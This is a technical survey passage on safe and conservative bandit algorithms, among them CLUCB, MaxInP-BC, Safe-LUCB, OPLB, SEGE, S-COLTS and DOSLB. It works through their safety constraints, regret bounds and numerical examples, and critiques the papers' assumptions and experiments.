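Scores also limit how much harm the constraint can measure. If the default scores 0.4 and α = 0.05, each round that includes the default adds at least 0.02 to the conservative budget. A pair of items that nobody would ever choose subtracts at most 0.38, however bad the items are, so 19 rounds that include the default are enough to offset it.

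### Why CLUCB's test fails

Deb and colleagues construct a case in which CLUCB's test never stops being too cautious, even when the learner knows the default's exact utilities and applies the test to the average utility of each pair. Each round offers two items with features (1, u), where u is random between 0 and 1. For α = 0.1, the true parameter is (0.5, 0.225), so every item has a utility of at least 0.5. The first feature is always 1, so it cancels in every comparison and the learner can never estimate its coefficient from the data. As long as the confidence set contains the true parameter, it also contains (0, 0.225), under which no item has a utility above 0.225.

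Each exploratory round therefore counts for at most 0.225 in the test, while the floor rises by at least 0.45 a round. To make up the difference, the learner has to use the default in at least 45% of rounds forever, so its regret grows in proportion to T. This caution is unnecessary, because the default in this example is always the worse of the two items and every possible pair is safe.

The example rules out only the unchanged test. Deb and colleagues note that subtracting the default's features from those of each exploratory pair cancels the unknown component and gives a valid test.

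### Certifying gaps and falling back usefully

Their own algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, avoids absolute utilities. It fits θ by logistic regression on past comparisons and discards any item that is certifiably worse than another. From the remaining, promising items it picks the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain. That uncertainty gives a number c such that, if the confidence set is correct, every promising item is within c of the best one. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so each promising item scores at least 1/2 − c/4. If Λ is the certified budget so far and s(b) the default's score, MaxInP-BC shows the pair when

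Λ + 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)s(b) ≥ 0.

A pair with c ≤ 2α always passes.

If the pair fails the safety test, an ordinary conservative learner would play the default. Here that would mean comparing the default with itself, which gives a random result and no information. MaxInP-BC instead pairs the default with the promising item whose difference from it is most uncertain. The constraint allows any partner because the pair contains the default. By the triangle inequality, this comparison is at least half as uncertain as the rejected one, so the learner keeps narrowing the confidence set used in its safety test. Early in a run, however, almost every item still counts as promising, so the partner may be a poor one.

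With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round and regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

d√T/κ + Δd²/(κ²α²s²).

The abstract gives the first term as d√(T/κ), which is smaller than what the theorem proves. Regret compares the best item with the average of the two displayed, so a bad partner raises regret even though it doesn't count toward the constraint. Δ is an upper bound on the default's utility gap, s is the lowest score consistent with that gap, and κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible utility differences. When one item is much better than the other, the user's choice is nearly certain, so it gives little information about the size of the gap. If utilities can differ by 2, 1/κ² is about 91, and if they can differ by 5, it is about 22,600.

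The main theorem assumes that the learner knows the default's score exactly. This is an odd assumption, since the score depends on the best item, which the learner is trying to find. But the same guarantee holds if the learner knows only Δ. The learner then uses s as the default's score when crediting a fallback and 1/2 when testing a pair.

A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles nonlinear utilities using any online logistic-regression method with a known bound on its prediction loss. It cannot certify individual pairs, so it converts that bound into a limit on total regret so far and explores only when its accumulated budget covers the corresponding loss in score.

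### Experiments and language models

Deb and colleagues ran both algorithms for 10,000 rounds on 50 random synthetic problems per setting. In the main linear test, with ten features, 50 items per round and α = 0.05, the constraint requires the ratio of the learner's total score to the default's to be at least 0.95. The unconstrained algorithm's mean ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC's mean ratio never fell below 0.991, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained algorithm. Always choosing the default gave 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC.

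In the main nonlinear test, BTIGW-BC was allowed to do 2% worse than the default (α = 0.02), but its mean ratio never fell below 1.014, so it did better than the default throughout. Its regret was 2.69 times that of its unconstrained counterpart.

These results don't test the theorem's safety guarantee. Deb and colleagues shrank MaxInP-BC's confidence radius to a twentieth of its theoretical size, choosing the factor on separate runs to minimise regret while meeting the constraint. They acknowledge that this puts the safety results outside the theory. They also measured violations on the average ratio across runs, which can stay above the floor even when individual runs fall below it. The full theoretical radius would be of little help at this scale. For ten features, α = 0.05, δ = 0.01, λ = 1, vectors of length at most 1 and a default scoring at least 0.4, the theory guarantees an end to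 fallbacks only after about 7 billion rounds.

Deb and colleagues motivate this work with language models, which developers commonly fine-tune on human comparisons. In their analogy, the displayed pair corresponds to two responses shown to a user. They argue that someone who is repeatedly offered two unhelpful answers has little reason to keep trusting the system. But their experiments involved no language model and no human judgments, only random utility functions over at most a few dozen items per round. The constraint would also protect only how much users like the better answer, so a harmful answer that users prefer would get a high score.

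### Limiting the loss itself

All the floors so far are fractions of the default's performance, so the permitted loss grows with the length of the run. With a default that earns 0.5 a round and α = 0.1, the learner may be 500 behind after 10,000 rounds. Hu and colleagues, whose baseline has to play every arm some of the time, bound the loss itself. For an ordinary bandit with losses between 0 and 1, and a baseline that plays each arm with probability at least p, the expected shortfall after T rounds is at most

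2(3 + ⌈log₂(2T/p)⌉).

With p = 0.1, the additive bound is 28 after 100 rounds and 42 after 10,000. The fractional floor allows only 5 after 100 rounds, and it remains the tighter of the two until about round 680. The additive bound is therefore better suited to a company that can absorb an early loss than to one that might run out of cash in its first month.

Playing the baseline earns a learner slack under a fractional floor, but under an additive bound the learner has to beat the baseline to earn any. Hu and colleagues' algorithm starts with equal weight on the learned policy and the baseline. If the policy's own regret exceeds an allowance, the algorithm restarts with twice the allowance and half the previous starting weight. It restarts only about log T times. Between restarts, it doubles the policy's weight only after a phase in which the learner's estimated gain over the baseline exceeds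 3r, where r starts at 1 and doubles along with the weight. The learner can lose at most 2r in the current phase. By the time r reaches 8, the learner has gained more than 3(1 + 2 + 4) = 21 and can lose at most 16.

Because these gains are only estimates, a single run can lose more than the bound. The accompanying bound on regret relative to the best action is also very loose. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, it exceeds 5 million even before being multiplied by an unspecified constant, although no learner could lose more than 10,000.

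## How can every single action be kept safe?

Under a per-round constraint, a learner can't use surplus from earlier rounds to offset a risky trial, so it needs another way to reach unfamiliar actions. In linear bandits, it can use the features that actions share, because trying safe actions also gives it some information about the safety of untried ones.

Papers on this problem use different signs and symbols. Here an action is a vector x of d features, with expected reward ⟨θ⋆, x⟩ and expected cost ⟨μ⋆, x⟩, where μ now refers to costs instead of mean rewards. Both θ⋆ and μ⋆ are fixed and unknown, and every action taken must satisfy ⟨μ⋆, x⟩ ≤ τ.

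### The certified safe set

The learner estimates μ⋆ from the costs c₁, c₂, … it has observed, by regularised least squares:

μ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ cₛxₛ, where V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ.

Around μ̂ it then forms a confidence ellipsoid of the kind that CLUCB uses for rewards. Most of the methods below give it the radius

β = R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ,

where R is the sub-Gaussian constant of the noise, L bounds the length of any action, and S is a known bound on the length of μ⋆. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains μ⋆ in every round. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the highest cost that any μ in the ellipsoid gives to action x is

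⟨μ̂, x⟩ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The certified safe set is the set of actions whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. If the ellipsoid contains μ⋆, every action in the set is safe, however the learner chooses among them. The methods differ mainly in how they make that choice and how they collect data while the set is still small.

Suppose an action is a single number x, such as a dose, and its cost is μx. The true μ is 0.8, but the learner knows only that it is at most 2. The cost limit is 0.5, so at first only doses up to 0.25 are certainly safe. Suppose the confidence interval for μ has half-width 0.3/√(Σx²) and, for simplicity, that the estimate at its centre is exact. After 25 plays at 0.25, the half-width is 0.24 and the largest plausible μ is 1.04, so the safe limit rises to about 0.48. Another 25 plays at 0.48 raise the safe limit to about 0.55. If the learner had stayed at 0.25, even 100 plays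 in total would have raised it only to about 0.54, because at a small dose the effect of μ is small compared with the noise.

The certified limit slowly approaches the true limit of 0.625. To certify a dose of 0.6, the learner needs Σx² = 81, which takes more than 200 further plays.

When actions have several features, their direction matters as well as their size. A learner that varies the dose of only one of two drugs learns nothing about how the other affects safety, so the certified set stays narrow in the other drug's direction.

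### Safe-LUCB

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a learner that never observes costs. The paper assumes that μ⋆ = Bᵀθ⋆ for a known matrix B, so reward and cost depend on the same unknown parameter, and the learner infers costs from rewards. (The paper minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, which only changes signs.) One motivating example is a power company that manages demand to save money without violating the grid's operating limits. The learner needs no separate cost measurements, but if B is wrong, the certificate may be wrong too, and the learner has no cost data to reveal the error.

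The Safe-LUCB algorithm has two phases. In the first, it plays random actions from a set that is safe for every permitted parameter. If θ⋆ has length at most S, this set contains every available x with ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S, just as doses up to 0.5/2 were safe in the example. In the second phase, it recomputes the certified safe set each round and plays the action from that set with the highest plausible reward.

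The random phase is needed because the usual argument for optimism assumes the learner could have chosen the best arm. UCB's analysis relies on this when it compares the upper bound of the chosen arm with that of the best arm. Here the learner may not yet have certified the best safe action x⋆. Let Δ be the amount by which the cost of x⋆ falls below τ. The pessimistic cost of x⋆ exceeds its true cost by at most 2β√(x⋆ᵀV⁻¹x⋆) (with Bx⋆ in place of x⋆ in Safe-LUCB), so the learner certifies x⋆ once this bound is at most Δ. Random play in all directions makes the smallest eigenvalue of V grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the condition eventually holds wherever x⋆ lies.

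The random phase may take a long time. With two features, B the identity matrix, τ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1, R = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and S, L and λ all equal to 1, the formula prescribes almost 15,000 random rounds for a run of 10,000. The learner also has to know Δ to use the formula. Amani and colleagues suggest a variant that estimates a lower bound on Δ as it goes and stops exploring when that bound justifies it. This variant did better in their simulation, but they don't analyze its regret separately. If x⋆ lies exactly at the limit, Δ is zero and no finite amount of exploration is guaranteed to certify that x⋆ is safe.

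### OPLB and its wider reward bounds

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, do without a random phase. Their learner observes a noisy cost along with each reward, θ⋆ and μ⋆ need not be related, and the available actions may change from round to round. It has a known safe action x₀ and knows its cost c₀, which is below τ. (If c₀ is unknown, the learner first plays x₀ repeatedly until it has a cautious estimate of the safety slack τ − c₀.)

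In each round, their algorithm OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit) chooses a policy π, a probability distribution over actions, and draws an action from it. The policy's pessimistic expected cost must be at most τ. Since the learner already knows the cost of x₀, it estimates only the part of μ⋆ perpendicular to x₀, which ensures that playing x₀ always satisfies this constraint. OPLB picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

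OPLB uses the standard radius β for costs but multiplies it by 1 + 2/(τ − c₀) for rewards. To see why, let π⋆ be the best safe policy, g = τ − c₀ the slack, and w the half-width of the confidence interval for the expected cost of π⋆. The pessimistic cost of π⋆ can be as high as τ + 2w, so OPLB may have to reject π⋆, but it can accept a mixture that follows π⋆ with probability η = g/(g + 2w) and plays x₀ otherwise.

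Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the mixture's reward is at most 1 − η = 2ηw/g below that of π⋆. The half-width for the mixture's reward is at least ηw, so multiplying it by 1 + 2/g adds at least 2ηw/g to the mixture's optimistic reward, which covers the shortfall. The mixture's optimistic reward is therefore at least as high as the true reward of π⋆. The policy that OPLB picks has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's, so the usual argument for optimism applies again.

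Wider cost bounds would shrink the set of certified policies, and the reward bounds would have to be even wider to compensate. Widening the reward bounds cannot make OPLB unsafe, because the safety test does not use them, but it does make the learner explore more. The multiplier is 6 with a slack of 0.4 and 41 with a slack of 0.05.

### A safe policy can draw an unsafe action

OPLB's limit applies to the expected cost of the policy, so a single action drawn from it may have an expected cost above τ. Pacchiano and colleagues' simulation has four arms with mean rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If the limit is 0.1, the best permitted policy plays the first and last arms with equal probability, which gives an expected reward of 0.4 and an expected cost of 0.1. The learner therefore plays an arm with twice the permitted cost in about half the rounds. More data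 would not change this, since a learner that knew all the means would do the same. If each round were a patient and each arm a drug, about half the patients would get a drug with twice the permitted toxicity.

A limit on each action would leave only the first arm, with a reward of 0.1. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint is looser than a limit on each action and expect it to yield more reward.

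If the available actions form a convex set, the learner can play the policy's average action instead of drawing one at random. Reward and cost are linear, so their expected values stay the same. OPLB's safety test depends only on the policy's average action, so that action passes whenever the policy does. For example, every patient could get half a dose of a drug instead of half the patients getting a full dose. This may not work for a choice among four different drugs, because there may be no way to average them.

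### Mixing in a little exploration

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least b. This is equivalent to a cost limit of τ = −b, where cost is minus reward. The learner knows a baseline action that earns at least b₀, so its slack is b₀ − b.

Their algorithm, SEGE, explores by moving a small step from a safe action towards a random one:

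x = (1 − ρ)·x_safe + ρ·u.

The available actions form an ellipsoid with longest diameter D, and u is a random point on its surface. Moving a fraction ρ of the way from x_safe to u changes the action by at most ρD, and reward changes by at most S per unit of distance, so the step is safe if ρ is at most (b₀ − b)/(SD). In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, b₀ is 2.24, b is 80% of b₀, S is 1 and D is 2, so ρ is 0.224. At first x_safe is the baseline, but SEGE later replaces it with the action that has the highest lower bound on reward, if that bound is at least b₀.

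SEGE plays the action that would be best if its current estimate of θ⋆ were exact, but only if that action's lower bound on reward is at least b and the smallest eigenvalue of V meets a threshold proportional to √t. Otherwise, it explores by taking a random step. Because these random steps provide the exploration, SEGE doesn't need optimism. It therefore also needs less computation, since finding the most optimistic action is NP-hard in general, while SEGE only solves convex problems.

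Unlike the other methods, SEGE lets the user choose a risk level δₜ for each round, and the action in that round is safe with probability at least 1 − δₜ. A constant δₜ of 0.01 would allow ten expected violations in 1,000 rounds. To bound the chance of any violation in the whole run, the user has to choose levels that have a small sum. In the simulation, the levels added up to 0.1, and SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 runs. CLUCB, which protects only the running total of rewards, fell below the per-round floor early on, although its regret grew more slowly at first.

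### Thompson sampling and stage-wise conservative bandits

Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic choice with a random one. In each round, the learner draws a parameter from a distribution centred on its estimate and plays the action that would be best if that parameter were correct. In a safe version, the learner uses the draw only to choose among actions in the certified set, which still depends on the full confidence ellipsoid.

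According to Pacchiano and colleagues, Safe Linear Thompson Sampling, a 2019 method, limits the cost of each action rather than the average cost of a policy. It assumes a fixed convex set of actions in which x = 0 is safe and has zero cost. Its proof also requires the set to contain every x of length at most τ/S, the same kind of starting set as in Safe-LUCB. It is simpler than OPLB, but its optimisation step can still be intractable, and its experiments used several approximations.

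Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use Thompson sampling under a reward floor like Khezeli and Bitar's. Every action must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times that of a baseline action. The algorithm usually samples a parameter and plays the best certified action for it. If no action is certified, or the smallest eigenvalue of V is still too low, it plays the baseline mixed with a little random exploration, as SEGE does. They also give a version that uses optimism instead of sampling.

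When the safety constraint is a minimum reward, the best action always satisfies it, because no action has a higher reward. The best action exceeds the minimum by at least α times the baseline's reward, so a finite amount of exploration is enough to certify that it is safe. When the constraint is on a separate quantity, the best safe action may lie exactly at the limit. Moradipari and colleagues also study a separate constraint with its own unknown parameter, but they assume that the reward-maximising action does at least as well on the constraint as the baseline does. This assumption excludes the hard case, in which more reward means more risk.

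In one of their simulations, the baseline earns 0.5 a round, α is 0.2, and the learner switches from mixed baseline actions to better ones within the first 3,000 rounds. The published rule doesn't seem to allow such an early switch. With their parameters, at most about 7% of each mixed action can be random, and the eigenvalue condition would take at least about 30,000 rounds to satisfy. They seem to have simulated a looser rule than the one they analyse.

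### Several agents, several tasks

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the method to a network of agents that all play the same action in each round. Each agent has its own reward parameter, and the network maximises the average reward. The introduction describes each agent as having to keep up with the baseline, but the formal constraint covers only the average. Suppose two agents each earn 0.5 under the baseline and α is 0.1. An action that earns 0.9 for one and nothing for the other satisfies the constraint, because its average of 0.45 is exactly the minimum allowed.

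The agents repeat each new action for several rounds while they exchange messages with their neighbours to estimate the average reward. The algorithm checks safety only before the first of these rounds. If the baseline's reward can change from round to round, the safety floor may rise above the repeated action's reward.

Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, give each task its own action and floor. They assume that the tasks' reward parameters share a low-dimensional subspace, so data from one task help with the others. The learner starts with mixed baseline actions, then plays the action that looks best under its current estimates, without checking a certified safe set.

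Safety then depends on having enough data. If the learner's estimate of every action's reward is off by at most e, its choice earns at most 2e less than the best action. The choice is safe if 2e is no more than α times the baseline's reward plus the gap between the best action's reward and the baseline's. With a baseline of 0.5, a best action of 0.6 and α = 0.1, e can be at most 0.075. Lin and Moothedath prove that the estimates are accurate enough if each phase has enough samples, but the required number depends on properties of the unknown parameters. The schedule is fixed, so in a run of 10,000 rounds the mixed phase ends after 100 rounds, whether or not the estimates are accurate enough by then.

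The proof also assumes that the features of the played actions are independent Gaussian vectors. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner picks actions because they look good under its estimates, so their features depend on past data. A confidence ellipsoid does not need this assumption. Lin and Moothedath report that their algorithm met the constraint consistently in experiments with synthetic data and film ratings. But the noise in the synthetic rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the synthetic experiments hardly test what happens when the estimates are poor.

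## What does safety in every round cost?

A per-round limit raises regret because the learner has to pass over the best safe action, x⋆, until it can certify it. Write U for the optimistic reward of the action xₜ that the learner plays. Its regret in that round is

[⟨θ⋆, x⋆⟩ − U] + [U − ⟨θ⋆, xₜ⟩].

The second bracket appears in any linear bandit. It is at most twice the half-width of the confidence interval for the reward of xₜ. Playing an action narrows the interval in that action's direction, so the half-widths at the played actions sum to at most order d√T, ignoring logarithms, whichever actions the learner chooses.

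Without a safety constraint, the first bracket is at most zero by the usual optimism argument. With one, x⋆ may lie outside the certified set, and even the optimistic estimates for points inside the set may be lower than the true value at x⋆, so the bracket can be positive. Amani and colleagues call it the "regret of safety".

### Scaling towards the safe action

The mixture argument from OPLB's proof also shows how much reward the learner can lose by staying safe in every round. With safety slack g = τ − c₀ and a confidence half-width w for the cost of x⋆, the learner can certify an action a fraction η = g/(g + 2w) of the way from the known safe action x₀ to x⋆. If x₀ earns D less than x⋆, this mixture earns (1 − η)D less than x⋆, which is at most 2wD/g.

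Suppose g = 0.4 and D = 0.5. With w = 0.05, the mixture can go 80% of the way to x⋆ and gives up 0.1 in reward. With w = 0.005, it can go 98% of the way and gives up about 0.012. The mixture works even if x⋆ lies exactly at the limit, where the learner might never certify x⋆ itself.

If w fell like 1/√t, the total shortfall would be of order (D/g)√T. But w shrinks only if the learner plays actions informative about x⋆, and the methods differ in how they choose such actions.

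### From T^(2/3) to √T

If the cost of x⋆ is below the limit by a known amount Δ > 0, Safe-LUCB needs only on the order of log T/Δ² rounds of random exploration to certify that x⋆ is safe. Its total regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

If Δ is zero or unknown, the proven regret rate is T^(2/3). After m random rounds, w is of order 1/√m, and each later round can add about that much regret. Total regret is then of order m + T/√m, which is smallest when m is about T^(2/3).

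The faster rate helps only in long runs. In the previous section's example, with two features and Δ = 0.1, the formula for a known Δ requires almost 15,000 random rounds, while the general formula requires about 1,550 for a run of 10,000 rounds. Knowing Δ shortens the random phase only in runs longer than about 320,000 rounds.

OPLB has regret of order d√T/(τ − c₀), up to logarithmic factors, even when the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit. It needs no random phase because its wider reward bounds make it more likely to choose uncertain actions, and playing an action reduces the uncertainty about both its reward and its cost.

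That depends on observing costs. In Safe-LUCB's setting, the learner has to infer them from rewards through the known matrix B. If B swaps two features, the action (1, 0) has reward θ₁ and cost θ₂, so playing it gives no information about its cost. Pacchiano and colleagues note that OPLB does not immediately give a √T rate for this problem except in special cases, and Amani and colleagues left open whether T^(2/3) could be improved. Later methods therefore achieve a better rate partly because they observe costs directly.

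### Does a small slack have to be expensive?

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound for multi-armed bandits in which each policy's expected cost must stay within the limit. Let there be K ≥ 4 arms with unit-variance Gaussian noise, and let

B = max{ √((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6(τ − c₀)²) }.

If T is at least max{K − 1, 24eB}, then for any algorithm there are mean rewards and costs for which its regret is at least B.

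The first term is the usual lower bound for a bandit without constraints. The proof of the second term uses an arm whose cost is either 2g above the limit or g below it. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 1/g² plays of the arm, and each of those plays loses reward if the arm is above the limit. The example in the proof has mean rewards of up to 4, although the theorem is stated for rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling the rewards keeps the order 1/g² but changes the constant 1/6.

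OPLB's upper bound multiplies √T by 1/g, while the lower bound scales with the larger of √T and 1/g². The two bounds have the same order in the shortest runs the theorem covers, where T is of order 1/g², but the upper bound has a larger order in longer runs. With four arms, 10,000 rounds, a slack of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 17. The upper bound for the multi-armed version of OPLB is about 127,000, which is more than any learner could lose in that many rounds. A small slack does increase regret, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it multiplies regret in long runs.

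### Why the shape of the action set matters

The scaling argument assumes that the actions between x₀ and x⋆ are available. This holds if the action set is star-convex around x₀, meaning it contains the straight line from x₀ to each of its points. The learner can then move along the line in small steps, using the costs it observes to certify that the next step is safe.

When actions are isolated, requiring safety in every round can make √T regret impossible. Suppose there are two actions, x₀ = (1, 0) and x₁ = (0, 1), with rewards 0.1 and 0.9. The cost limit is 0.5, x₀ has cost 0.2, and x₁ has cost either 0.3 or 0.7. Playing x₀ gives no information about the cost of x₁, so a learner that must be safe with probability 1 − δ can have at most probability δ of ever playing x₁. If the cost of x₁ is actually 0.3, the learner's expected regret is at least 0.8(1 − δ)T.

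Now suppose every action on the line between the two is available. An action 60% of the way to x₁ costs either 0.26 or 0.5, so it is safe in both cases. With unit-variance noise, the learner needs about 280 plays of this action for the midpoint between these two costs to be two standard errors from each. It gives up about 90 in reward during these plays and can then move to x₁ if x₁ is safe.

OPLB limits only a policy's expected cost, so it could play x₁ with probability 0.6 from the first round even if the two actions were isolated. According to *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), later work strengthened this constraint to hold with high probability rather than only in expectation.

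### Choosing a direction first

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) presents one of those later methods. Its known safe action is zero, where the constrained quantity is also zero, so the slack is the full limit, τ. Along any line from zero on which reward increases, the best safe action is the farthest one the limit allows, so the learner's main problem is to find the right direction.

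ROFUL chooses a direction using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. It picks the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those that could plausibly be safe. It then shrinks that action towards zero until its pessimistic cost estimate is at most τ, and plays the result.

When the confidence bounds hold, x⋆ is always among the plausibly safe actions, so the action ROFUL picks looks at least as good as x⋆ really is. If ROFUL shrinks it by a factor γ, the optimistic reward of the played action is at least γ⟨θ⋆, x⋆⟩. With w now the half-width at the played action, the algebra of the mixture gives 1 − γ ≤ 2w/τ. The regret in that round is then at most

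2w(1 + ⟨θ⋆, x⋆⟩/τ).

Because w belongs to an action the learner actually played, the half-widths add up to order d√T, and total regret is of order d√T/τ.

This matches the order of OPLB's bound, but ROFUL does not need a fixed multiplier based on the worst case. Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with an OPLB-style algorithm on 30 random problems with limits between 0.25 and 1, and 30 with limits between 0.05 and 0.25. ROFUL had lower average regret with the larger limits. With the smaller limits, average regret was similar, but ROFUL's results varied more.

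If every wrong direction is worse than the best by at least a fixed amount, ROFUL chooses wrong directions only about log²T times. A variant that is given this amount can settle on one direction, which leaves a one-dimensional problem, so its long-run regret is of order √T/τ and does not depend on the dimension d. If there are only a few possible directions, another algorithm, Safe-PE, has regret of order √(dT)/τ². However, ROFUL did better than Safe-PE in a simulation with ten directions, even though ROFUL's bound is weaker.

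### Cheaper computation

Optimistic methods are already NP-hard in general, and the certified set makes them harder to run. The pessimistic cost contains the square root √(xᵀV⁻¹x), so each unknown limit adds a second-order cone constraint, which is slower to handle than a linear one.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) replaces these constraints with linear ones. In each round, its algorithm, S-COLTS, adds random noise to its estimates of the reward and of every constraint, then solves the resulting linear program. The solution may be unsafe, so S-COLTS moves it towards the known safe action until its pessimistic cost is within the limit. The cone constraint then has to be checked only along a single line, which is easy. If the slack g is unknown, S-COLTS first plays the safe action for order 1/g² rounds to estimate it.

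With high probability S-COLTS never breaks a limit, and its regret is

(1 + D/g)·Õ(√(d³T)),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors and g is the smallest slack if there are several limits. The factor 1 + D/g comes from the same scaling argument. It is 6 when D = 0.5 and g = 0.1, but only 1.5 if the safe action is nearly as good as the best one and D = 0.05. The table gives Gangrade and Saligrama's comparison of methods that never break a limit. All the regret bounds also carry this factor.

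| Method | Regret, up to logarithms | Main computation in each round |
|---|---|---|
| OPLB and similar methods | d√T | NP-hard in general |
| Relaxed versions of these | d√(dT) | About 2d problems with cone constraints |
| Safe Linear Thompson Sampling | d√(dT) | One problem with cone constraints |
| S-COLTS | d√(dT) | One linear program |

With ten features, the additional √d makes the bound about three times larger than OPLB's, ignoring constants.

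If each constraint had its own independent noise, a draw would often make x⋆ look unsafe under at least one of them. With ten constraints and an even chance of x⋆ looking safe under each, it would look safe under all ten in only about one draw in a thousand. S-COLTS therefore draws one random vector, scales it by the current uncertainty, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from every constraint estimate. A draw that makes x⋆ look more rewarding then also tends to make it look safer.

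### Why √T remains, and what small violations buy

All these rates contain √T, even for easy problems. In an ordinary linear bandit whose permitted actions form a known polytope, a region with flat sides and corners, an optimistic learner plays only corners. If the best corner is clearly better than the rest, regret grows only like log²T. When some sides are unknown, the learner must also learn exactly where the best corner is.

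Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (later titled *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*), prove that logarithmic regret cannot be guaranteed when the constraints are unknown. They total the reward shortfalls and the constraint violations separately, and a good round cannot offset a bad one in either total. For every algorithm there is a problem in which at least one of the two expected totals is of order √T or more over T rounds, even though every corner other than the best safe one is clearly worse or clearly unsafe.

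In one example, the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 each round. The reward is x, and the cost ax must be at most 1/4, where a is either (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2. With κ = 0.01, the best safe x is about 0.505 in the first case and 0.495 in the second. With unit-variance noise, telling the cases apart takes on the order of 1/κ² = 10,000 rounds. Until then, a learner that must stay safe in both cases can't choose x above 0.495. If the first case is true, it loses about 0.01 in reward per round, which adds up to about 100, or √T, over T = 10,000 rounds.

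If small violations are acceptable, the learner can avoid most of this loss. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, DOSLB, chooses directions as ROFUL does but plays the optimistic action without shrinking it. Under mild conditions, its reward shortfall grows only as log²T, while its total violation is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. It also needs no known safe action. The proof shows that DOSLB identifies which limits meet at x⋆ after about log²T mistakes, even though it cannot locate x⋆ exactly.

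The violations get smaller over time. For any fixed tolerance ε, the total violation beyond ε grows only like log²T. For example, if the learner exceeds the limit by 1/√t in round t, the total violation over 10,000 rounds is about 199, but the part beyond a tolerance of 0.05 is about 19, all of it in the first 400 rounds.

DOSLB's optimisation is NP-hard, but Gangrade and Saligrama give a practical alternative, R-COLTS. It draws several noisy versions of the problem in each round and plays the solution with the highest apparent reward. Its regret and total violation are both of order √(d³T), so it loses DOSLB's logarithmic regret.

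Chen and colleagues defend small violations in drug trials by arguing that a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score, for example, has practically the same effect on a patient. But if an unknown limit determines x⋆, DOSLB will slightly exceed that limit in almost every round. Once it has identified the right limits, each action it plays earns at least as much as x⋆, and x⋆ is the only safe action that earns that much, so any other action it plays must be unsafe. A designer could keep the total violation of the true limit to order log²T by setting the learner's limit ε below the true one, but the learner would then usually lose reward roughly in proportion to ε in every round.

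## How does a total budget differ from a limit on every action?

DOSLB accepts many small violations in exchange for more reward. A resource budget is a constraint that itself allows a broader trade of this kind, because the learner may use more of the resource in some rounds if it uses less in others.

### Bandits with knapsacks

Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins set out the standard model in *Bandits with Knapsacks*. In each of at most T rounds, the learner plays one of m arms. It then sees the reward and the amount of each of d resources that the arm consumed, all between 0 and 1. Each resource has a budget, and the run stops as soon as total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. Time counts as one of the resources. For a shop with limited stock, for example, the arms are prices, and each sale earns the price and uses up one item.

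The best plan may be a mixture of arms. Suppose there are d arms, each of which always earns 1 and uses one unit of its own resource. With B units of each resource and enough time, playing a single arm earns at most B, while taking turns earns dB. The paper therefore measures regret against the best policy of any kind. That policy is hard to compute, so the analysis uses a linear programme whose value is at least as high. If ξₐ is the number of plays of arm a (fractions allowed), r(a) its mean reward and cᵢ(a) its mean consumption of resource i, the programme is

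maximise Σₐ ξₐ r(a), subject to Σₐ ξₐ cᵢ(a) ≤ Bᵢ for every resource i and ξₐ ≥ 0.

*Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) writes the same programme per round. Its solution is a set of probabilities for the arms that keeps expected consumption per round to at most B/T. OPLB puts the same kind of limit on its policy in every round.

Suppose the default action has reward 0.5 and cost 0.2, an alternative has reward 0.9 and cost 0.8, and the learner has 1,000 rounds and a total cost budget of 500. The best plan is to play each action 500 times, for a reward of 700. The programme's dual assigns a value of 0.667 to each unit of cost and 0.367 to each round. One default play uses one round and 0.2 units of cost, which are worth 0.367 + 0.133 = 0.5, the same as its reward. The alternative's resources are worth 0.9, also the same as its reward. The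 best plan would not include an action that earned less than its resources were worth.

### Prices that rise with use

The learner doesn't know these prices, so the algorithm PrimalDualBwK estimates them as it goes. It rescales consumption so that every resource has the same budget B, and then does the following:

1. It plays each arm once and sets every price to 1.
2. In each later round, it computes an upper confidence bound on each arm's reward and lower confidence bounds on its consumption.
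3. It plays the arm with the highest optimistic reward per unit of estimated expense, where the expense is the arm's optimistic consumption at current prices.
4. It multiplies each resource's price by (1 + ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the lower bound on the arm's consumption of that resource and ε = √(ln d / B).

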